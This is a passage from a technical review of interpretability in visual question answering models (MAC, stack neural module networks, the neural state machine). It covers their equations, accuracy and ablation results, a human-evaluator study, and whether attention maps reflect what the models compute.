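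If someone took the red mug off the desk, the mug program's `and` step would return a map of zeros, and `exist` would give "no". MAC computes its maps with softmax, so step 2 would still have to highlight something, perhaps the blue mug, and the map couldn't show that nothing was found. The memory vector would have to contain that information, or the classifier would have to infer it by comparing the memory with the question.

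### Accuracy and ablations

In 2018, MAC answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly, with less than half the error rate of the best earlier model in Hudson and Manning's comparison. Its lead was much larger when the models were trained on a random tenth of the training questions (70,000), where MAC scored 85.5% and the other leading models scored between 49.0% and 54.9%. Always giving the most frequent answer for each type of question scores 42.1%. On questions that people wrote about CLEVR images, MAC scored 81.5% after further training on 18,000 such questions. Some of its errors were plausible misreadings of new words, such as taking "caramel" to mean yellow rather than brown. MAC did worse on GQA, which uses photographs, where the best of Kim and Lee's training runs briefly passed 54%. Amizadeh and colleagues later tested MAC on visually hard GQA questions.

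Hudson and Manning also trained versions with one part removed or changed:

| Version | Full CLEVR | A tenth of CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| basic MAC | 98.9% | 84.5% |
| with self-attention and memory gate | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| whole question vector as control, no word attention | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| control and memory merged into one state | 93.9% | 64.7% |
| separate weights for each cell | 97.8% | 67.5% |
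| attention over plain word vectors | 98.3% | 61.4% |
| memory holds only the latest $r_i$ | 98.2% | 84.5% |
| classifier does not receive the question | 97.8% | 64.7% |

Choosing a few words at a time matters most, since accuracy on the full dataset falls by 18 points without it. Merging control and memory lowers accuracy by 5 points on the full dataset and 20 on the small one. Sharing one cell across all steps works better than training separate cells, which is fairly strong evidence that CLEVR does not require specialised modules. These results concern only learning and accuracy, and a design that helps a model learn faster does not necessarily make its steps easier to interpret.

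More surprisingly, the version whose memory holds only the latest $r_i$ loses 0.7 points on the full data and nothing on the small set. Its classifier gets all its information about the image from the last step's weighted average of region features, and earlier steps matter only because they influence where the last attention map falls. On CLEVR, therefore, the model gains little from carrying results forward in its memory.

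### The case for transparency

Many VQA models multiply or add question and image vectors together early on, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the result came from the question and which from the image. In MAC, the question can affect the memory only through an attention map over the image and, in versions that have one, the gate. Hudson and Manning describe these as "interpretable discrete distributions" and argue that keeping the question and image separate improves both generalisation and transparency. The attention map is a narrow channel, with less than a hundredth as many numbers as the feature maps that PG+EE's modules pass on.

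Hudson and Manning also argue that the attention maps follow the structure of the question. In a blog post on the model, they work through a question about the material of a yellow thing to the right of a small cube that is in front of a green object. MAC attends first to the words for the green object and to a green cube in the image. It then attends to "small cube in front" and to a purple cube, ignoring the other small cubes, and finally to the yellow cylinder on the right of that cube. It correctly answers "rubber". The question never mentions purple, so simple colour matching is an unlikely explanation for the link between words and regions. In the published maps for counting questions, the early steps attend to "many" and "or", which Hudson and Manning interpret as the model identifying which operation to perform.

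Some quantitative evidence suggests that the steps contribute to the answers. Accuracy rose with the number of cells up to about eight. When Kim and Lee cut their MAC networks from four cells to two, accuracy fell only slightly on questions about a single object's attribute (99.6% to 97.5%), but considerably on the other types. This larger drop on more complex questions would be unexpected if the steps didn't affect the answers.

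### How typical the published maps are

The evidence that the maps themselves are readable is a set of chosen examples from networks with three, four or six cells, while the 98.9% accuracy comes from a network with twelve. In the guide to their code, *Compostional Attention Networks for Real-World Reasoning*, Hudson and Manning (2018) recommend four to eight cells for visualisation because longer networks find more effective methods that "tend to be less interpretable". Using fewer cells lowers accuracy only slightly on CLEVR, where Kim and Lee's four-cell networks averaged 98.6%.

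Kim and Lee trained MAC five times at each of several network lengths, changing only the random starting weights, and the learned attention maps varied greatly between runs. For "Are there more green blocks than shiny cubes?", the most attended word in one twelve-cell network went from "cubes" to "there" to "green" to "than", then alternated between "green" and "shiny". Accuracy hardly varied, so the answers leave the order of the steps largely undetermined. To fix this, Kim and Lee made the word attention change smoothly over time. A four-step network trained this way reached 98.9% accuracy, and different runs attended to the phrases in the same order. They measure interpretability by the total distance the attention moves, which gives better scores to short, orderly sequences whether or not these match the computation.

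A check against the positions of real objects was less favourable. Khan, Kuehne and colleagues (2021), in *Found a Reason for me?*, built a set of CLEVR questions with boxes around the objects that each answer depends on, trained MAC on answers alone, and compared its attention with the boxes. At intermediate steps MAC often attended to the corners of the image. In one of their examples it answered correctly without attending to the right object at any step. (Hu and colleagues had asked people to judge MAC's steps in 2018.)

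The equations suggest one way that attending to a corner could be useful. Doing so adds the corner's features to the memory, and a later step could use them as a signal, for instance that the question asks for a count. Khan and colleagues' maps do not establish that this happens, but the possibility weakens the argument from the narrow channel, because a map can carry information about the question without selecting anything the question mentions.

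### What a correct-looking map leaves open

Suppose the mug run produces the maps in the table above. The word attention at step 1 peaks on "laptop", but the vector it weights there is a state of the LSTM, which has already processed the whole question. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) argue that such a weight in a text classifier applies to a word in its context, and that training does not reward the classifier for preserving each word's identity. They therefore added training terms that keep each state close to its own word. MAC's training on answers does not reward this either. Using plain word vectors for attention lowers its score by only 0.6 points on the full dataset but by 23 points on the small one, so the context in the LSTM states evidently helps. The state for "mug" may therefore already include "left of the laptop".

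In that case step 2 might not need the result of step 1. A region's features can also reflect what is near it, since convolutions compute them from a wider patch of the image. A control vector that means "red mug left of a laptop" could therefore match the red mug's region directly, and the second map would look the same as if the model had started from the laptop and moved left. One could distinguish these cases by replacing $m_1$ with the memory from an image of a desk where the laptop is somewhere else, and checking whether the second map moves.

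Attention to the right word also doesn't show how the model interprets it. Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2024), in *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language*, trained five four-cell MAC networks, which averaged 97.7% on CLEVR, and then tested them on new kinds of questions, such as "Are there spheres that are small or metal?" for scenes in which the spheres were both. CLEVR defines "or" inclusively, so the answer should be "yes". Early in training the networks mostly gave that answer, but by the end three of the five answered "no" more than half the time. CLEVR uses "or" only in counting questions, so the yes-or-no form was unfamiliar and the result may overstate how often the networks misinterpret "or". Even so, networks with nearly the same test accuracy interpreted "or" differently, and a peak on "or" in a word map would not show which meaning a network had learned.

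The image map has a similar limit. It shows which regions contributed to $r_i$, but not whether the write unit keeps the red mug's colour, shape, position or none of these. In a version with the memory gate, a $g_i$ of 0.95 means the step contributes only 5% of the new memory, however sensible its map looks. Marois and colleagues found a case in which the map was right but the answer was wrong. In the CLEVR test that swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders, MAC's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 79.5%. Asked for the shape of a gray cylinder, the model attended to the correct object and to the word "gray", but answered "cube". In training, every gray object with flat sides had been a cube. The map did not show that the features behind it mixed colour with shape.

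Reading the memory cannot settle the matter, because its 512 numbers, like the channels of PG+EE's feature maps, have no fixed meaning. Multiplying every memory by the same invertible matrix and adjusting the learned matrices around it to compensate would leave every attention map and answer unchanged. Much can be hidden in the memory, as counting shows. If two mugs had identical features and each received a weight of 0.5, their average would equal the features of one mug, so the count would have to come from something else. MAC's wrong counts are mostly off by one, and it tends to undercount when objects are heavily obscured. For this reason, Hudson and Manning suspect "some sort of 'continuous' counting", which is quite different from counting the highlighted objects one by one.

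The classifier then receives the question again. Hudson and Manning included this direct path because some questions refer to things that have no counterpart in the image. As a result, reasoning can also take place after the last map. In the mug run, the final memory might record that a red mug to the left of the laptop exists, or it might record only the two objects and their positions, in which case the classifier would use $q$ to work out "left of". The classifier can also favour whichever answer is most common for that type of question. A MAC network trained on the full dataset without the path still scores 97.8%, so the memory can hold nearly everything the answer requires. But that network is trained separately, so its score doesn't measure how much reasoning the standard classifier does.

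## Stack neural module networks and a test with human readers

MAC could be trained without program labels, but its steps had no names. In 2018 Hu and colleagues tried to combine named steps with training on answers alone. Their stack neural module network (Stack-NMN) keeps most of the modules of N2NMN, their 2017 model, but no longer has to choose a single module at each step. They also showed people the steps of both Stack-NMN and MAC, and measured how clear the steps seemed and whether they helped people predict when a model would answer wrongly.

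### A layout made of weights

N2NMN needed reinforcement learning to choose its modules. In Stack-NMN, a controller gives every module a weight at each step, all the modules run, and the model uses the weights to average their results. This makes the choice differentiable, so backpropagation can train the layout together with the modules.

The controller closely resembles MAC's control unit. At step $t$ it combines the question vector $q$ with the previous step's instruction $c_{t-1}$ and computes the module weights. Without the constant terms, the formulas are

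$$u_t = W_2[W_1^{(t)} q,\; c_{t-1}], \qquad w^{(t)} = \text{softmax}\big(\text{MLP}(u_t)\big)$$

where MLP is a small neural network. The controller also attends to the words of the question, and the weighted average of their LSTM states becomes the new instruction $c_t$, which every module receives. As in MAC's control unit, the image plays no part, so a given question always gets the same layout.

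Find, And, Or and Filter work as they did in N2NMN, and Transform is a new name for relocate. A Scene module computes a map from the image alone, and NoOp does nothing, so that short programs can fill the fixed number of steps. Hu and colleagues merged exist, count and describe into a single Answer module, and the four comparison modules into Compare. This makes the layout a little less informative, because "Is there a mug?" and "How many mugs are there?" now end in the same module, and a reader can distinguish them only by the attention to the words.

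### Passing maps on a stack

A comparison needs two attention maps, so the model has to keep the first one while it works out the second. It does this with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. The stack has slots $A_1, \dots, A_L$, each with room for one map, and a pointer $p$, which is a list of numbers with a 1 for the top slot and 0 for the others. To push a map $z$, the model moves the pointer up one slot and writes the map there:

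$$p_i \leftarrow p_{i-1}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad A_i \leftarrow A_i(1 - p_i) + z\,p_i$$

To pop a map, it reads the slot under the pointer and then moves the pointer down:

$$z \leftarrow \sum_i A_i\,p_i, \qquad \text{then} \qquad p_i \leftarrow p_{i+1}$$

Both operations consist of shifts, multiplications and additions, so they are differentiable.

Take the question "Is the thing to the left of the laptop the same size as the blue mug?" and the desk with three regions, which contain the red mug, the laptop and the blue mug. The stack starts with a uniform map in slot 1. With invented, perfectly clean maps, a run might look like this:

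| Step | Module and main words | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Pointer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find, "blue mug" | 0, 0, 1 | unused | slot 2 |
| 2 | Find, "laptop" | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | slot 3 |
| 3 | Transform, "left" | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | slot 3 |
| 4 | Compare, "same size" | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | slot 1 |

Transform pops the laptop's map and pushes a map of the red mug in its place, while the blue mug's map waits underneath. Compare then pops both maps, adds up the image features under each, and scores the possible answers. (Popping moves the pointer but doesn't erase the slot.)

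The table assumes that one module has all the weight at each step. In general, every module $m$ works on its own copy of the stack, and the model averages the copies:

$$A^{(t+1)} = \sum_m w_m^{(t)} A_m^{(t)}, \qquad p^{(t+1)} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_m w_m^{(t)} p_m^{(t)}\Big)$$

The softmax is meant to keep the pointer close to a single slot. Without scaling, it would turn a pointer of 0, 1, 0 into about 0.21, 0.58, 0.21, so it needs a scale factor that the printed formula leaves out. The model also runs Answer and Compare at every step and takes its final answer from the sum of their scores, each multiplied by the module's weight at that step.

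Averaging could make the steps unreadable, because no single module's name would describe a step that mixes several. If the controller split the weight evenly between Transform and Find at step 3, for example, Find would leave the laptop's map in slot 3 and push a new one above it. The averaged slot 3 would then be 0.5, 0.5, 0, and the pointer would lie halfway between two slots.

The stack has one clear advantage for human readers over MAC's memory, whose numbers have no fixed meaning. Apart from the instructions, which depend on the question alone, the steps pass each other only attention maps, and a person can look at all of them.

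### How discrete the layouts became

When trained on answers alone, Stack-NMN reached 93.0% accuracy on CLEVR, 24 points more than N2NMN reached without expert layouts. With expert layouts, Stack-NMN reached 96.5%. On the VQA dataset of photographs, where a parser produced the expert layouts, they made almost no difference (66.0% with them, 65.5% without).

Despite the concern about blending, the controller mostly put its weight on one module at each step. After training without expert layouts, the average entropy of the module weights, a measure of how spread out they are, was 0.082. Hu and colleagues interpret this as over 98% of the weight on one module. With expert layouts, the figure was over 99.99%. But an average can hide exceptions. The entropy would be about the same if the controller split its weight evenly between two modules at roughly a tenth of the steps and put all its weight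 on one module at the rest.

A more direct test forced the layout to be discrete by giving the top module at each step a weight of 1 and the others 0. Accuracy on CLEVR fell from 93.0% to 90.0% for the version trained without expert layouts, and from 96.5% to 94.8% for the version trained with them. Hu and colleagues conclude that the trained model works much like earlier module networks and not like a blend of many modules. That seems right for most questions, but the version without expert layouts needed the minor weights for at least 3% of them. The 1.7-point loss in the version with expert layouts is harder to explain, because one module already has nearly all the weight. Perhaps the other modules' small contributions to the answer scores add up over the steps and change the answer when the scores are close.

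The list of top modules is therefore a fairly accurate record of which modules ran, but not of what they computed, which the answer loss still does not check.

### What the evaluators saw

Hu and colleagues recruited evaluators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.50 per example. They compared Stack-NMN with expert layouts, Stack-NMN without them, and MAC with twelve steps. For each step, the evaluators saw the attention map over the image and the words with the most attention. For Stack-NMN, they also saw the name of the module with the highest weight.

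In one task, the evaluators saw the model's steps and final answer and rated whether it was clear what the model was doing, choosing "clear" (4 points), "mostly clear" (3), "somewhat unclear" (2) or "unclear" (1). The task used 200 examples per model.

The other task tested whether people could learn anything true about the model's behaviour from the steps. Hu and colleagues took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly and 100 that it had answered wrongly, hid the answers, and asked the evaluators to predict whether the model had got each one right. Someone who learned nothing from the display would be right about half the time.

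| Model | Clarity (1 to 4) | Failure prediction | 95% interval | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layouts | 3.47 | 0.545 | 0.476 to 0.614 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 0.625 | 0.558 to 0.692 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 0.565 | 0.496 to 0.634 | 98.9% |

Both versions of Stack-NMN scored at least 0.87 points higher than MAC for clarity on a four-point scale. With 200 ratings per model, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.3, even if the ratings were as spread out as the scale allows. The difference of 0.14 between the two versions of Stack-NMN is much less certain.

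### What the intervals allow

The widths of the intervals are consistent with 200 separate judgements per model, of which 109 were correct for the version with expert layouts, 125 for the version without them, and 113 for MAC. Only the version without expert layouts is clearly above chance. MAC's interval just includes 0.5, and 0.5 is well inside the interval for the version with expert layouts. The results therefore do not show that the version whose steps people rated clearest helped them predict failure, although a modest benefit, with accuracy up to about 0.61, remains possible.

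The evidence for differences between models is weaker still. Stack-NMN without expert layouts beat MAC by 0.06, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.04 to 0.16. The two versions of Stack-NMN differ by 0.08, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.18. The study would have needed around a thousand judgements per model to detect a true difference of 0.06 reliably. Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that users can understand their model and predict its failures better than they can with other models. The clarity ratings support the first half of that claim, but 200 judgements are too few to support the second.

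A score of 0.625 would also be of limited use in practice, where the model fails on far fewer than half of questions. Suppose people recognise right and wrong answers equally well, and the model answers 1,000 questions with 93% accuracy. They would flag 44 of the 70 wrong answers but also 349 of the 930 right ones, so only about one warning in nine would be justified.

### Why clarity and prediction might come apart

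Hu and colleagues suspect that the version trained with expert layouts did worse on prediction because it had learned to imitate them. Its layout may look intuitive but not reflect how the model solves the problem. Without expert layouts, only the answer loss shapes the layout, so it may be closer to what the model needs.

This is plausible, but the chosen modules do run, so any mismatch between the layout and the computation would have to be inside them. For example, a Find module might do part of Transform's work. The study can't confirm this because it did not compare any module's output with the objects it should have selected. The difference between the two versions may also be noise.

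The difference in scores may also come from which questions each model got wrong. MAC gets about one CLEVR question in 90 wrong, while Stack-NMN without expert layouts gets one in 14. MAC's hundred failures were therefore probably on unusually hard questions, such as counting objects when one is half hidden, and errors like an off-by-one count may leave little trace in the maps. A weaker model also fails on easier questions, where a person may notice that it looked at the wrong object. Showing every model's steps for the same questions would have made the scores easier to compare, though it would not have removed this problem entirely.

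The test also had no group of evaluators who saw only the image and the question. People can guess that the model is likely to fail on a long question about a crowded scene, whatever the maps look like. Chandrasekaran and colleagues included such a group in their 2018 study. Always predicting success was right 58.3% of the time, and people who had seen neither explanations nor the model's earlier results were right 62.7% of the time. Practice with feedback raised accuracy by 13 points, while attention maps again made no significant difference. A small neural network given the probabilities of all the model's possible answers predicted its failures with 81% accuracy, so those probabilities contained signs of failure that the maps did not convey to people.

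The clarity result does not isolate the effect of modules either. The MAC displays had twelve steps, more than Stack-NMN used on average, and Hudson and Manning themselves recommend shorter networks for visualisation. The Stack-NMN displays also had module names. A reader who sees "find" next to a highlighted mug may call the step clear because of the label, regardless of what the module computed. A simple way to measure the labels' effect would have been to compare the same Stack-NMN maps with and without names.

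### Later studies with readers

Larger studies of other visual explanations have found similar gaps. *HIVE* (2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations increased people's trust even in wrong predictions and did not let them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

The most similar recent study had more encouraging results. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that answers questions about scanned pages in three visible steps. It computes a heatmap of relevant regions, draws a box around the likely location of the answer, and then generates the answer from the contents of the box alone. The study's 17 participants saw the page, the heatmap, the box and the answer. They judged the model to be right in 88% of cases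 where it was right and in 9% of cases where it was wrong.

That looks far better than 0.625, but the 9% comes from only two examples where the model was wrong, which every participant saw. Participants could also check the answer against the page, and no group worked without the explanations. A second part of the study is closer to the 2018 test because it hid the answer. Participants used the heatmap, the box and the page to answer the question themselves. They succeeded 88% of the time on examples where the model had been right and 15% of the time where it had been wrong, and their confidence fell from 6.4 to 3.4 on a seven-point scale. If this holds up with more than two failures, a bad box is a useful warning that the model may be wrong.

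The box has an advantage over any map in Stack-NMN because the model cannot use anything outside the box when it writes the answer. The heatmap is a weaker constraint. When Indrehus and colleagues blanked out the parts of it that overlapped with the most relevant regions, accuracy on one dataset fell only from 33.5% to 28.1%. Participants also rated the heatmap as less relevant than the box. However, restricting the model to the box made its answers worse. On the same dataset, it scored 0.43 on a standard measure of how closely answers match the correct text, compared with 0.77 for the model it was based on.

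People may also be poor judges of when an explanation is helping them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves, using heatmaps that marked the decisive stretch of each curve. Some groups saw heatmaps shifted to cover only part of that stretch. Participants predicted 69% of the decisions with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% with 85% overlap and 54% with 70% overlap. Guessing would give 50%. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their success only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

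The curves were artificial and each explanation had a single step, so the percentages do not apply to VQA. But the shifted heatmaps looked as tidy as the correct ones, and people had no way to check them in the task. A reader of Stack-NMN's maps can at least see whether a highlighted object is a mug, but not whether the module used the map as its name suggests.

Some errors are also hard to spot even when the evidence is in view. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people written reasoning about images, with errors inserted into most of it. Readers flagged 69% of the texts with contradictions, 39% of those with a missing step and 16% of those without errors. The reasoning concerned moral judgements, so the comparison is distant. Still, a Find map that highlights only two of three mugs has the same kind of fault as a text with a missing step, because everything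 it shows is correct and the reader has to notice what is absent.

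## The neural state machine

The steps of MAC and Stack-NMN work on unlabeled image features, so a reader can see which part of the image a step attended to but not what information it extracted there. In *Learning by Abstraction*, Hudson and Manning (2019) tried to change this by turning the image into a description before reasoning starts. Their neural state machine (NSM) predicts a scene graph and then moves attention from object to object along the graph's relations. The name comes from the finite automaton, a theoretical machine that is in one of a fixed set of states at a time and may change state with each input. In the NSM, the objects are the states, the relations are the transitions, and the question supplies the inputs. Unlike the automaton, the NSM spreads a probability distribution over all its states, which keeps every step differentiable.

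### One vocabulary for image and question

The model has a vocabulary of 1,335 concepts from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with human-annotated scene graphs. The vocabulary includes 785 kinds of object, 170 relations and 303 attributes, and the attributes fall into 77 types such as colour and material. These numbers add up to 1,335 if the types count as concepts too. Each concept $k$ has an embedding $c_k$, a vector of 300 numbers. The embeddings start as GloVe vectors, which are similar for words that occur in similar contexts, and training then adjusts them.

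An object detector finds up to 50 objects in the image. For each object and each type of property $j$, it predicts a probability distribution $P_j$ over the concepts of that type. A second network predicts the relations between objects within 15% of the image's width and height of each other, so a mug and a laptop at opposite ends of a desk may have no edge between them. Both networks learn from the annotated scene graphs that come with GQA, while the NSM's reasoning component learns only from question-answer pairs.

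Each object then receives one vector per type of property:

$$s^j = \sum_k P_j(k)\, c_k$$

Hudson and Manning call this a soft binding of concepts to properties. If the detector assigns a mug a 90% probability of being red and a 10% probability of being orange, the mug's colour vector is 0.9 times the embedding of "red" plus 0.1 times that of "orange". The same formula gives each edge $e$ a vector $e'$ for its relation.

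The model also translates the question into this vocabulary. It compares each word vector $w$ with all the concepts and with a default vector $c'$ that stands for words such as "is" and "the":

$$P_w = \text{softmax}(w^\top W C), \qquad v_w = P_w(c')\,w + \sum_k P_w(k)\, c_k$$

Here $C$ contains all the embeddings, including $c'$, and $W$ is a learned matrix. "Mugs" becomes almost exactly the embedding of "mug", while "is" stays almost as it was. An LSTM encodes the translated words as a question vector $q$, and a second LSTM produces a series of states $h_0, \dots, h_N$. Each state gives one instruction:

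$$r_i = \sum_w \text{softmax}_w(h_i \cdot v_w)\, v_w$$

The NSM forms each instruction by averaging the translated words, whereas MAC averages LSTM states, which may already contain information from the rest of the question. An NSM instruction with nearly all its weight on "laptop" is therefore nearly the embedding of "laptop" and can carry little information about other words, such as "red mug to the left of". This makes the NSM's instructions clearly easier to interpret than MAC's, although training still does not check which words the model chooses or in what order.

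### The transition rule

The attention $p_0$ starts out equal for all objects. At each step the model first works out what type of property the instruction concerns, by comparing it with a learned embedding $d_j$ for each type:

$$R_i(j) = \text{softmax}_j(r_i \cdot d_j)$$

Type 0 is the object's identity, types 1 to $L$ are the attributes, and type $L+1$ is relations, whose weight is written $\rho_i$ below. The model then scores every object $s$ and every edge $e$ against the instruction:

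$$\gamma_i(s) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{L} R_i(j)\,\big(r_i \odot W_j s^j\big)\Big), \qquad \gamma_i(e) = \sigma\big(r_i \odot W_{L+1} e'\big)$$

The function σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones. These scores are still vectors, which the learned weights $W_s$ and $W_r$ reduce to single numbers:

$$p^s_{i+1} = \text{softmax}_s\big(W_s\, \gamma_i(s)\big)$$

$$p^r_{i+1} = \text{softmax}_s\Big(W_r \sum_{(s',s) \in E} p_i(s')\, \gamma_i\big((s',s)\big)\Big)$$

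$$p_{i+1} = \rho_i\, p^r_{i+1} + (1-\rho_i)\, p^s_{i+1}$$

The distribution $p^s$ assigns more probability to objects whose own properties match the instruction. The distribution $p^r$ assigns more probability to objects connected to the currently attended ones by an edge in $E$ whose relation matches the instruction.

The last instruction, $r_N$, does not move the attention. It determines which properties the model retrieves from the final objects:

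$$m = \sum_s p_N(s) \sum_{j=0}^{L} R_N(j)\, s^j$$

A two-layer network receives $m$ together with $q$ and chooses one of the 2,000 most common answers.

### The mug question on the graph

For the question "Is there a red mug to the left of the laptop?", the graph of the desk has three objects and a "left" edge from the laptop to the red mug. Two steps are enough to answer it, although the model behind the published results uses eight. The numbers in this example are invented.

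| Instruction | Relation weight | Red mug | Laptop | Blue mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "laptop" | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| "left" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the "left" step, $p^r$ gives the red mug 0.94 and the other objects 0.03 each. No object has a property that matches "left", so $p^s$ gives each object a third, and the weighted average for the red mug is 0.88. The last instruction, "red mug", has equal type weights for identity and colour. If detection is perfect and the laptop is grey, $m$ is 0.47 "mug" + 0.44 "red" + 0.03 "laptop" + 0.03 "grey" + 0.03 "blue". The classifier can compare this mixture with the question and answer "yes".

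The order of the instructions matters more in the NSM than in the mug program. If "red mug" came as an ordinary step after "left", the model would attend to a red mug anywhere on the desk, even to the right of the laptop, because the formula for $p^s$ does not contain $p_i$. The NSM has no equivalent of the program's `and` step, which keeps only what both branches selected. It can only replace one selection with another or average the two.

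The NSM passes only two things from step to step: the instructions, which depend only on the question, and $p_i$, a set of at most 50 weights on detected objects. This information is as easy to inspect as what Stack-NMN passes between steps, and far easier than what MAC passes, but the NSM has no stack or memory in which to store a result for later. Chaperón Burgos (2023) tested it on types of question expected to be difficult for a model without memory. The NSM was almost perfect on a baseline set, but its accuracy fell on these questions, in some cases to chance.

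### Results on GQA

| Test | MAC | NSM |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 54.06% | 63.17% |
| unseen question content | 31.12% | 40.24% |
| unseen question structure | 47.27% | 55.72% |

In Hudson and Manning's 2019 comparison, the best single model other than the neural state machine scored 60.34% on GQA. To test their model on unseen content, they removed every question about food or animals from training and then tested it only on questions about those subjects. The detector still learned to recognise apples and dogs, so the test shows whether the model can answer questions about things it has only learned to recognise. A shared vocabulary should help, because the word "apple" and a detected apple have the same embedding. To test the model on unseen question structures, they trained it on questions such as "What is the [object] covered by?" and tested it on questions such as "What is covering the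 [object]?"

Hudson and Manning regard these results as the greatest strength of their approach. However, the NSM's lead over MAC is about nine points on all three tests, and both models score 23 points lower on unseen content than on ordinary GQA. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that the NSM was better overall rather than less affected by unseen content.

The appendix reports what happened without parts of the model, on GQA's smaller Test-Dev set:

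| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| full NSM | 62.95% |
| dense features in place of concepts | 58.48% |
| no relation types, all objects connected | 58.83% |
| no traversal, answer directly from the graph | 55.41% |
| simple baseline with the NSM's visual features | 47.82% |
| simple baseline with standard features | 46.55% |

Concepts add about 4.5 points and typed relations about 4. The new visual features raised the simple baseline by only 1.3 points, so Hudson and Manning attribute most of the NSM's gain to its design. Without traversal, the NSM has a scene graph but takes no steps, and it scores almost the same as MAC, which takes steps without a scene graph and which Amizadeh and colleagues later measured at 55.37% on the same set. Traversal raises the NSM's score by 7.5 points. Many of its correct answers may therefore not depend on the path that its attention takes.

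Better perception might have helped less than expected. Kochiev (2021), in *Neural State Machine for 2D and 3D Visual Question Answering*, rebuilt the model and gave it human-annotated scene graphs instead of predicted ones. It scored 67.16% on GQA, so about a third of its answers were wrong even with nearly ideal input. On CLEVR, again with the correct graphs, it scored only 52.24%, while MAC had reached 98.9% from pixels. Kochiev did not have Hudson and Manning's code, so part of the shortfall may come from the reconstruction. The model's lack of memory may also contribute, because many CLEVR questions require counting or comparing objects.

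### VQA-CP

Hudson and Manning also tested the NSM on VQA-CP (VQA under changing priors). *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced this benchmark, which redistributes the questions of the VQA dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. In its first version, the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test, so a model that has only learned to say "tennis" will do badly. The NSM scored 45.80%, and the best earlier model in the comparison scored 40.42%.

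*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) points out that answer frequencies in the VQA-CP test set are roughly the inverse of those in training, so a method can gain points just by avoiding answers that were common in training. Many researchers had also tuned their models on the test set, since VQA-CP has no official validation set. On some types of question, random answers beat the best published methods. The NSM has no component that steers it away from common answers, which makes its score more credible than many others.

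The neural state machine still did much worse under this change. In their reply to reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Hudson and Manning give a score of 68.2% on VQA v2, which has the same questions in the usual split, 22 points higher than on VQA-CP. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) found drops of at least 22% for large pretrained models with no concept vocabulary, so the vocabulary does not seem to have helped much. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) notes that VQA-CP tests only this one kind of change. A good score on it is no evidence about how a model handles new combinations of objects and attributes.

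### Are the concepts disentangled?

Hudson and Manning argue that the NSM is more transparent because it represents the image and question in a shared vocabulary and gives each object a separate vector for each property, which they call a disentangled representation. Their evidence for transparency is a set of example runs that show the concept nearest to each instruction and the objects it leads to. They did not test these displays on readers. They also do not report GQA's grounding score, which, as Kochiev explains, measures whether a model attends to the region relevant to the answer.

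Amizadeh and colleagues disagree. They classify the NSM as partially entangled, since it reasons over objects instead of pixels but represents those objects in an "uninterpretable latent space". In their view this limits how far anyone can interpret the learned steps. (Their own model uses logical formulas whose inputs are probabilities such as "this object is red".)

As a description of the objects, this seems too harsh. The dense visual features do not appear in the NSM's equations at all, and if one substitutes the soft binding into the formula for $m$, the result is

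$$m = \sum_{s,\,j,\,k} p_N(s)\, R_N(j)\, P^s_j(k)\, c_k$$

where $P^s_j$ is the detector's distribution for object $s$. Every factor in front of $c_k$ refers to a named object, property type or concept. Anyone can therefore list exactly how much "mug" and how much "red" went into $m$, as in the mug run, which is impossible for MAC's memory. The quantities differ, however, in whether anything in training ties them to their names:

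| Quantity | What it refers to | Labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| $P_j(k)$ | a named concept | yes, from scene graphs |
| word weights in $r_i$ | words of the question | no |
| $R_i(j)$ | a named type of property | no |
| $p_i(s)$ | a detected object | no |
| numbers in $\gamma_i$, $W_j$ and $q$ | nothing with a name | no |

Amizadeh and colleagues' claim about the operations is better supported. When an instruction contains "red", the model multiplies the colour vector by a learned matrix and then by the instruction, rather than looking up the detector's probability of "red". It learns what counts as a match only from the answers. If "orange" also gets a high score, the model will attend to orange mugs, and nobody could tell why from any labelled number in the computation.

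The equations do make one failure of neural module networks easier to notice. In the collapsed mug program, find[mug] also tested for colour. For the NSM to do this with the instruction "mug", $R_i$ would have to put weight on colour, which a reader could see. If all the weight were on identity, colour could affect the result only through the identity probabilities, for example if the detector gave red mugs a slightly higher probability of being cans.

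The averages lose information too. A distribution over 785 kinds of object cannot in general be recovered from 300 numbers, so different mixtures can have nearly the same vector. Averaging over objects is a more serious problem. If the attention is split evenly between a red mug and a blue laptop, and $R_N$ between identity and colour, then $m$ contains equal parts of "red", "mug", "blue" and "laptop", exactly as it would for a blue mug and a red laptop. A reader who has the individual factors can tell these scenes apart, but the classifier receives only the sum.

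### What the classifier can do

The classifier also receives $q$, an LSTM state with no labelled parts, and in the mug run it has to make the final comparison itself. If the question were "Is there a green mug to the left of the laptop?", the attention could follow the same path and $R_N$ could again choose identity and colour. The vector $m$ would then be identical, but the correct answer would change to "no", and only $q$ could account for the difference. Every visible step would look right, but after the last one an ordinary neural network would still have to decide whether the mug is the right colour.

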